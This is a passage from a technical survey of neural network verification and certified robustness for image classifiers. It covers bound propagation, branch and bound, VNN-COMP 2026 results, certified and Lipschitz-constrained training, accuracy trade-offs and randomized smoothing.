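Bound propagation cannot directly use a condition such as x ≥ 0, because its last step maximizes over the full input set. β-CROWN therefore adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Suppose the bound in the branch x ≥ 0 is y ≤ 0.4 − x. Over the full range from −1 to 1, the bound's maximum is 1.4, at x = −1, but that point is outside the branch. Within the branch, βx is never negative, so y ≤ 0.4 − x + βx also holds, and setting β = 1 gives y ≤ 0.4. In a deep network, the condition is on a hidden neuron, but the algebra is the same. The verifier optimizes the α and β values together.

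Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of subproblems. For five small image classifiers, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* lists search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. It reports that the bound almost always improves from one split to the next. The paper's method therefore splits several neurons at once, then searches the branch for the first subproblem it can prove. On 500 problems, this reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%, but the number of subproblems can still grow exponentially.

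The difficulty of verification also depends on how a function is written. For example, x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but the second form contains two neurons that are unstable whenever x can take either sign. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites existing networks in a similar way, making them harder to verify without changing their outputs.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same case distinctions as a single optimization problem. Each unstable neuron gets a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are

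*a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ z, a ≤ x + 1 − z.*

The constraints force a to equal x when z = 1 and to equal zero when z = 0. A general-purpose solver first lets z take fractional values, then branches where necessary. Adding the last two constraints gives 2a ≤ x + 1, the upper line from the worked example, so the solver starts from the same approximation as CROWN. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines optimized slopes with split constraints, uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

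### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

No choice of lines could have proved the worked example without splitting. For a single neuron, the tightest convex region around the graph of ReLU is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1. Applying this triangle to both neurons allows a = ½ and b = 0 at x = 0, which makes y = 1. CROWN with a slope of ½ therefore gives the best bound that any method can reach if it relaxes the two neurons separately. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

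A verifier can tighten the relaxation by adding constraints that involve several neurons. In the example, 2a ≤ b holds for every x, and adding it gives y ≤ 0 immediately. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane when it removes points that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. α,β-CROWN finds cutting planes in two ways, one of which derives them from the branch-and-bound search.

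Finding useful combinations among thousands of neurons is difficult. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint constraints for only a few neurons, which they choose with the rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split. Their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more problems than the standard one and took 17% less time. The test used only fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, so how much the method helps with larger perception networks is unknown.

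Semidefinite relaxations treat products of pairs of neuron values as additional variables and constrain the matrix of these products to capture how the neurons vary together. This gives some of the tightest known bounds for ℓ2 perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 10,000 neurons.

ℓ2 balls are awkward for ordinary bound propagation because it tracks each neuron with an interval, and a set of intervals describes a box. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the corners of a box around a ball lie about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Earlier work by some of the same researchers, SDP-CROWN, used ellipsoids as well as boxes, but only ellipsoids aligned with the axes. If two neurons compute almost the same combination of pixels, their possible pairs of values form a narrow, tilted ellipse. An upright ellipse around it also contains pairs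 in which one neuron is high and the other low, which never occur.

Chiu and colleagues keep the tilt and replace the expensive semidefinite condition with a cheaper one that is slightly stricter than necessary. The gain is large on networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constant. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, the share of images that each method verified was:

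| Method | Images verified |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.5% |
| Original SDP-CROWN | 9% |
| BICCOS (branch and bound with cutting planes) | 13.5% |
| New method | 39.5% |
| New method with branch and bound | 49% |

Attacks left 63.5% of the images correctly classified, so about one image in seven was neither verified nor successfully attacked. The strongest version of the new method took an average of 49 seconds per image. On five such networks, the new method verified between 27 and 63.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method, while multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants verified none. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points before branching, because simple bounds are already fairly tight for those networks.

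### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP compares these methods under common conditions. The tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Scoring per instance is unchanged from 2025, including the heavy penalty for a wrong verdict. The organizers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which keeps benchmarks with many instances from dominating. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, which in 2026 contained 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, up from the 16 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues described for 2025.

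| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. SuperSimple finished ninth overall but is a useful baseline, because it only runs a PGD attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap exists because it produced results on fewer benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, where it did take part, it managed 54 of the 139 proofs. Finding violations is mostly easy, it seems, and the elaborate machinery earns its keep on the properties that hold.

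Vibecheck is a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded". It combines established techniques, including zonotopes, optimized slopes and mixed-integer programming, with what its developers think may be a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It came within two percentage points of a tool that grew out of years of research. People who rely on its proofs are trusting a program that an AI system largely wrote, although the competition recorded no wrong verdicts for it.

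These totals are a poor guide to how robust networks are in general. The people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, perturbation sizes and time limits, and they often remove instances that are too easy. Many instances also don't involve images. The 1,080 in safeNLP, almost a third of the main track, come from two small text classifiers with a single hidden layer.

### What "scales" means for perception networks

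Claims that verification scales to large networks usually cite the number of parameters. The image benchmarks show why that number can mislead.

| Benchmark | Network | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proofs / counterexamples | Vibecheck: proofs / counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters, ImageNet | 18 | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 / 0 | 111 / 0 |
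| YOLO | Reduced object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 / 0 | 64 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two residual networks, 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual network, 17 convolutional layers | 200 | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 |
| Traffic signs | Three binarized networks | 45 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 22 |

(The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer, YOLO, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, and Bak proposed VGG-16, so neither leading tool faced an entirely unfamiliar test.)

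α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, even though VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table. This is partly because the specifications range from changes to a single pixel, which are easier to verify, to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel can vary, at most three of the 150,528 input values can change, and most neurons stay stable. The 18 proofs therefore don't establish that anyone can routinely verify VGG-16 against changes to the whole image.

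The benchmark also fixes in advance which pixels may change, whereas an attacker would choose them. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this harder problem, in which a few pixels anywhere in the image may take any value. For a 28 × 28 image and five altered pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion possible sets of positions. Checking them one by one is impractical, so the verifier tries to prove large groups of sets together and subdivides only the groups that fail. At five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool. The average times were 75 and 151 seconds, respectively. Letting the attacker pick the pixels makes verification much harder, even for these small classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

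The transformers are tiny by modern standards, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and clean accuracies of about 60%. Their designers also replaced a standard component, layer normalization, with one that is easier to verify. The perturbation is only 1/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved. The benchmark excludes images that a basic version of CROWN could verify and images that PGD could attack, so 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases and a poor measure of certified accuracy.

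Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. False proofs could easily go unnoticed on this benchmark because the known counterexamples had been removed. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. Until someone confirms its result, 123 is the safer figure for the state of the art. In 2026, NeuralSAT's developers also proposed ZonoGPT, which aims to verify large GPT models, but the competition had no benchmark for such models.

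Object detection needs a more complicated specification than classification. The YOLO network divides a 52 × 52 image into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 845 in total. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence. This rules out missing the object but allows extra boxes around things that aren't there, and a braking system would need limits on both errors. The detector has a much smaller backbone than the original YOLOv2, and its developers used adversarial training, so the 66 proofs out of 72 do not apply to detectors in current use.

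The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to a driving task, and no tool proved any of its 45 instances. Its networks restrict weights or activations to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The most accurate one classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the benchmark's instances. Most other tools found none, possibly because the restriction masks the gradient, as rounding the pixels does. The instances cover only nine images at five perturbation sizes, too few to estimate how often these networks fail.

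A high parameter count also doesn't reliably indicate that a network is hard to verify. Five tools solved all of one benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many neurons the perturbation leaves unstable, and this number grows quickly with the radius and with the number of inputs that can vary.

Time is the other constraint. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks allow 100 seconds per instance, so a test set of 10,000 images could take up to eleven and a half days. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers the next image long before such a proof is finished, so complete verification is suited to auditing a network on recorded images before deployment. Even a longer limit doesn't guarantee an answer. For another benchmark, the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from networks trained to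 be provable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, which took almost 35 days of computing in total.

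## How are networks trained to be provable, and what accuracy does it cost?

Whether a verifier can prove anything about a network depends largely on how developers trained it. Ordinary training only rewards correct labels on the training images, and the resulting networks are very hard to verify at useful radii. Developers can instead train a network to have tight bounds, or build it from parts that can't magnify a disturbance. Both methods make proofs much easier, but so far they also reduce accuracy a lot.

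### Why ordinary networks give useless bounds

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. If every input can change by up to r, interval bound propagation calculates that the neuron's sum can change by up to 10r in either direction. This bound is exact in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels that an attacker can change independently. In later layers, the effects of the inputs partly cancel. Interval bounds don't account for this, so they can widen tenfold at every layer. After seven such layers, a perturbation of 2/255 could become an interval extending almost 80,000 in each direction, which is too wide to show which class has the highest score.

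Adversarial training doesn't make a network easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*) trained a seven-layer network on attacked CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99%, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A sample of ten is, on its own, compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, but the result was the same for all five adversarially trained networks in the paper, including two that only classify handwritten digits.

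### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training runs a fast verifier on every training image and computes the loss from its bounds. For an image with label y, let mᵢ be a lower bound, over the whole norm ball, on how far the score of y exceeds the score of class i. The verified loss is

*L_ver = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)).*

If every mᵢ is positive, the verifier has certified the image. With two classes and a lead of 3 on the unaltered image, the ordinary loss is about 0.05, so ordinary training has little left to improve. If the verifier can only guarantee that the lead stays above −5, the verified loss is about 5, and training on that loss keeps adjusting the weights until the bound improves.

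The true worst-case loss lies between two quantities that one can compute:

*L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_ver,*

where L_adv is the loss on the altered image that an attack finds. Adversarial training pushes down the left side and certified training the right.

Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced the interval version of certified training in 2018. Training at the full radius ε from the start is unstable, so they increased ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the verified one. Later researchers shortened this schedule with better initial weights and extra regularization.

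Interval training discourages large weights and reliance on effects that cancel, because both widen the intervals. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that certified networks have sparser activations, meaning fewer of their neurons are on at once, and that these networks share many of their mistakes. The shared mistakes suggest that some images are hard for the whole approach, not just for one training method.

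### Why loose intervals train better

Melis and colleagues report that training methods based on tighter linear relaxations consistently do worse than those based on looser ones, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. They cite an earlier explanation by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize.

CROWN's bounds can jump during training, which gradient descent handles badly. CROWN bounds a ReLU neuron's output from below with a line, which commonly has slope 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. If the range is −1 to 1.01, the line falls to −1, but if it is −1 to 0.99, the line is flat at 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by a whole unit. Interval bounds don't jump this way because their endpoints move continuously as the weights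 change.

There is also evidence for a second explanation. Interval training produces networks for which intervals are fairly accurate, while training with other relaxations does not. This makes sense, because a relaxation that can already handle some cancellation puts less pressure on the network to avoid it. But a network with little cancellation can represent fewer functions, and too much of this pressure lowers clean accuracy.

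### Mixing the attack with the interval

Recent methods therefore apply much less interval pressure. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced, uses a weighted sum:

*L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.*

The weight α can be very small because the verified loss is often huge. In a similar method, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Another method, SABR, keeps the intervals narrow by computing them over a small box around an image found by an attack.

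These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. This does not invalidate the certificate, which depends only on a separate verifier that checks the finished network.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues list their results on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

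| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

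These networks produced the 2,994 timeouts in 60,000 checks, and the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounts for almost half of them. Each timeout leaves an image undecided, so the true robust accuracy of that network is between 60.3% and 74.6%. For the standard network at 8/255, the range is 35.5% to 36.8%.

The same seven-layer architecture, trained without a certification term, reached nearly 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Melis and colleagues. Compared with that baseline, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 6 percentage points at 2/255 and about 33 at 8/255.

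Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 35.28% for plain interval training, which others had carefully retuned, and 35.84% for their own method. This is a gain of about half a point since 2018, while the sampling error on the test set is almost a point either way.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing four methods across many settings. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so they ran an automated search of 300 training runs per method and kept the runs with the best trade-offs. At 8/255, all four methods, including the two oldest, produced some of these runs. Some apparent progress in the literature came from poorly tuned baselines. In their search, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, beat its best published clean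 accuracy at 2/255 by almost six points.

Kaulen and colleagues found that published results tend to be too high because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness was worse in every comparison they ran on CIFAR-10.

Verification remains slow even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left the best compromises unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, which seems sensible given how little the extra time helped.

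### Networks that can't magnify a change

The other route is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which avoids a search at verification time. If the constant is at most K, a binary classifier that uses the sign of a single score f(x) as its label is certain to keep that label within

*radius = |f(x)| / K.*

A score of 0.6 with K = 1 gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.6, or 153/255. With K = 3, the radius is 0.2, or 51/255. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division, so it could in principle run at a camera's frame rate.

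Dividing every weight in the last layer by ten divides both K and the score by ten, so the radius stays the same. To get a larger radius, the known bound K should be close to the true Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives too large a value. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

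Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, which preserves all distances, so a chain of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activation functions between them should preserve length too. ReLU never increases a distance, but it can shorten a vector. For example, it turns (−3, 4), which has length 5, into (0, 4), which has length 4. Over many layers, these losses shrink the differences between scores and therefore the certified radii. Taking absolute values instead gives (3, 4), which still has length 5.

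*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used these ideas to build networks with up to two billion parameters. Ordinary convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, are hard to use here because, as Hu and colleagues proved, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

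Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to be the main obstacle to building larger networks. Earlier methods rebuilt each matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, which took considerable computation. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, approximated with a few matrix products. The approximation errors build up, so training replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

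On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for radius 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, a large gain over the earlier network's 14.2%. The gain at 36/255 is smaller, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters and extra synthetic training images had already reached 40.7%.

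Even radius 1 is small for an ImageNet photograph. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 150,528 values, and raising each of them by just one of the 255 brightness steps changes the image by about 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The certificate for radius 1 therefore does not cover brightening the whole image by one step, though it does cover larger changes to a few pixels.

More training data helps on smaller images. Hu and colleagues found that when they trained only on CIFAR-10, enlarging the network eventually lowered certified accuracy because the network overfitted. With synthetic training images and 512 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.7% and certified accuracy at 72/255 rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

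### Where the missing accuracy goes

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the leading RobustBench network keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialized network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. ReLU networks reach about 36%. The gap of more than 33 points between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy has several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

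Attacks may be missing counterexamples, so the leading network may be less robust than it appears. A better attack lowered the runner-up's RobustBench score by about two points. No evidence so far suggests a loss of 30 points, but nobody can rule it out because no verifier can handle such networks at this radius.

There is much more direct evidence that loose bounds matter. Chiu and colleagues raised the share of images verified for one adversarially trained network from 0.5% to 49% by changing only the verifier. The network was already robust on the additional images, but the older bounds were too loose to prove it. That experiment used an ℓ2 ball, but the same problem probably affects the seven-layer network that survived 42% of attacks but had no proofs in ten attempts.

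Restrictive training clearly contributes too. Melis and colleagues used that network as a teacher for a second one with the same architecture, which they trained with an added interval loss. The student's certified accuracy was 35.84%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%. These differ by less than a point, so neither loose bounds nor missed attacks can matter much for the student. But the student was almost 20 points less accurate than the teacher on clean inputs and 5.3 points less accurate under attack.

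Those 5.3 points are a small part of the 33-point gap. Most of the gap is between the teacher and the RobustBench leader, both adversarially trained networks without certificates. The leader is far more capable and had much more training data. A fair comparison would need certified training at that scale, but scaling up may help certified training less than one would hope. In the benchmark above, widening the network at 8/255 slightly lowered certified accuracy, from 35.49% to 34.60%. One comparison can't establish a trend, but this result fits the idea that interval training stops a network from using extra capacity.

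### Is the cost inherent?

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for an artificial problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has thousands of weak features, each of which is random noise shifted slightly towards the label. With 3,072 weak features and a shift of 0.054, each one is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.108 can reverse all the weak shifts but can't flip the strong feature.

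In 5% of unaltered examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones indicate the correct class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right, by making the weak features wrong. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

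The proof is correct, but it is unclear how much it explains about photographs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so the unavoidable loss in this example is about five points of clean accuracy, far less than the 33 points that certified training loses at 8/255. The example also assumes that the two classes overlap, since random noise can produce any combination of weak features under either label.

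Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues questioned that assumption in 2020. They found that the closest two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by about 54/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Balls of radius 8/255 around two images can touch only if the images are within 16/255 of each other. If the classes as a whole are as far apart as the training images, a perfect robust classifier exists, because it can give each input the label of the nearest class.

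However, distances measured in a finite sample are weak evidence that the classes are separate. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, practically every pair with different labels would differ by more than 3 in some feature. That is many times the attacker's limit of 0.108, yet the classes overlap completely. With thousands of dimensions, almost any sample looks well separated. Better evidence is that people rarely change their minds about a photograph when its pixels change by 8/255.

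Even if the classes are separate, the argument only proves that a good classifier exists. Finding it would require knowing an image's distance to every possible cat image, and developers have only the cat images in the training set. Giving each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image mislabels more than half of them. Yang and colleagues therefore attributed the trade-off to training methods and poor generalization. The LipNeXt results fit this view, since more data and a larger network improved both clean and certified accuracy.

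Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the Bayes error limits the certified robust accuracy that any training method can reach. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when the same input can occur with different labels, such as a blurry photograph that might show either a cat or a dog. A classifier that is right everywhere in a ball around an input is also right at a random point in that ball. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs, and perturbation can lower that accuracy by making the classes overlap more.

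This reasoning is sound, but jittering adds no error if the classes are more than 2ε apart. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' position, and the dispute is about how much the classes of real photographs overlap. Zhang and Sun estimate this by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adding them up. In 3,072 dimensions, with a few thousand images per class, their estimate may depend heavily on how wide the bumps are, because wide bumps overlap even when the true classes do not.

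They also derive stricter limits, which count an image as a complete loss if its own label, or that of any possible image in its ball, is at all uncertain. This includes an image that is 99.9% likely to be a cat. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that certified accuracy as researchers normally measure it can exceed such a limit, because the normal measure assumes that every image in the ball has the same label as its centre. They offer a separate formula for the normal measure, but it too requires knowing the distribution.

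For CIFAR-10, their analysis gives an upper bound of 67.49%, compared with a best certified accuracy of 62.84% in 2023. The 2023 figure is for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, so the bound presumably is too. If so, it already looks doubtful as a limit on accuracy as normally measured. The RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255. Either attacks are missing counterexamples for at least 6% of the test images, or the bound is too low. Certified accuracy at 2/255 has since reached 66.04%, so a gain of another two points would refute the bound.

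## What does adding random noise to the input guarantee?

Unlike certified training, which alters a network until a verifier can handle it, randomized smoothing leaves the network unchanged and takes a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of an image. If the vote is lopsided enough, a short argument from probability theory proves that no small change to the image can overturn it.

### The smoothed classifier

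Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

*g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest.*

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, the noise in a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, while certified radii are mostly between 0.5 and 3. The protection works because an attack that moves the image by δ also moves the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the distributions before and after the attack overlap almost completely, so the base classifier's vote over the noisy copies can't change much.

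### Deriving the radius

Suppose f gives the label "stop sign" to at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above ½. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that g keeps that label under every change with an ℓ2 norm below

*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).*

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 99% of it lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

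The proof uses the worst base classifier for a given δ, which labels a share p of the original cloud "stop sign" but as little as possible of the shifted cloud, so it uses that label where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted one. The ratio of the original density to the shifted density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily in that direction. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "stop sign" on the near side and another label on the far side.

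If a share p of the original cloud lies on the near side of the boundary, the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. If an attacker moves the image by less than that, more than half of the cloud is still on the near side, and "stop sign" still wins. Because this is the worst base classifier, "stop sign" also wins with every other base classifier that gives it a share p of the original cloud.

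With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, or 297/255. A change within that radius can still lower the share of "stop sign" votes, to 91% at worst for a length of 0.5 and to 63% at worst for a length of 1.0.

R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p and σ without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier has the same p but changes its label.

### What a sample can establish

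Computing p exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its share. The second batch has to be fresh because the winning class in a sample tends to be slightly overrepresented in that sample. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned to the guessed class and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.14, compared with 1.16 if p were known to be exactly 0.99.

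Sampling costs more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Suppose all n copies agree. If the true share were below α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would have had a probability below α, so at an error rate of α the lower bound is

*p ≥ α^(1/n).*

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this gives p ≥ 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. That is the largest radius the method can certify with these settings, even for a classifier that outputs "stop sign" for every image and so has an infinite true radius. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 4.3σ with a million, so ten times the computation adds roughly half a σ.

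Lowering the error rate, which is the chance of a false certificate, reduces the maximum certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies, an error rate of one in a million still allows a radius of about 3.6σ.

Forward passes account for most of the certification time. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds and an ImageNet image in 110 seconds.

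### Which classifier has the guarantee?

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still fail when the input changes slightly, so a system that certifies g in the laboratory but runs f once per frame on the road has no guarantee.

Predicting a label with g also takes many passes through the network, though fewer than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 noisy copies of each image to predict a label, which took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. A 30-frame-a-second camera captures four or five frames in that time. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

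An attacker can still make the procedure abstain most of the time with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius R. The guarantee only keeps the winner's share of the vote above one half, so such a change can bring the vote close to a tie. For a car's sign reader, returning no label could be as bad as returning the wrong one. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could instead certify a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

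### Cleaning each noisy copy

A high p requires a base classifier that recognizes very noisy images, and ordinary classifiers don't. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which is to put a restoration network in front of an existing classifier:

*f(x + z) = classify(denoise(x + z)).*

The theorem holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the certificate needs no assumption about the denoiser. A poor denoiser reduces p or leads to the wrong label, but it can't make the certificate false. Purifiers such as DiffPure lack this guarantee, and their robustness figures fell when attackers computed better gradients. The certificate covers changes to the camera frame only if the noise is added before the restoration network, because noise added afterwards only protects against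 changes to the restored image.

Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers, which came close to the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues only when the classifier's internals were available during training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model instead. Such a model learns to remove noise from inputs of the form

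*√a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,*

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. Smoothing produces image + σ · noise, so the method picks the level at which (1 − a)/a = σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √a. For σ = 0.5, measured on the model's own pixel scale, a is 0.8. The model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels it.

The table compares the ImageNet results with those from 2019. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 500 test images, while Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 images.

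| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified, 2019 (trained on noise) | Certified, 2022 (diffusion denoiser) | Clean accuracy, 2019 / 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 71.1% | 67% / 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 54.3% | 57% / 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 44% / 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 44% / 60.0% |

(The 2019 paper's own summary lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0. That can't be right, because 100,000 copies at σ = 0.5 certify at most 1.9. Carlini and colleagues list the 19% next to the clean accuracy of the σ = 1.0 network.)

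The small sample limits the results in the last row. With 10,000 copies and σ = 1.0, an image can be certified at radius 3.0 only if at most three copies get a different label. More copies might have certified more images.

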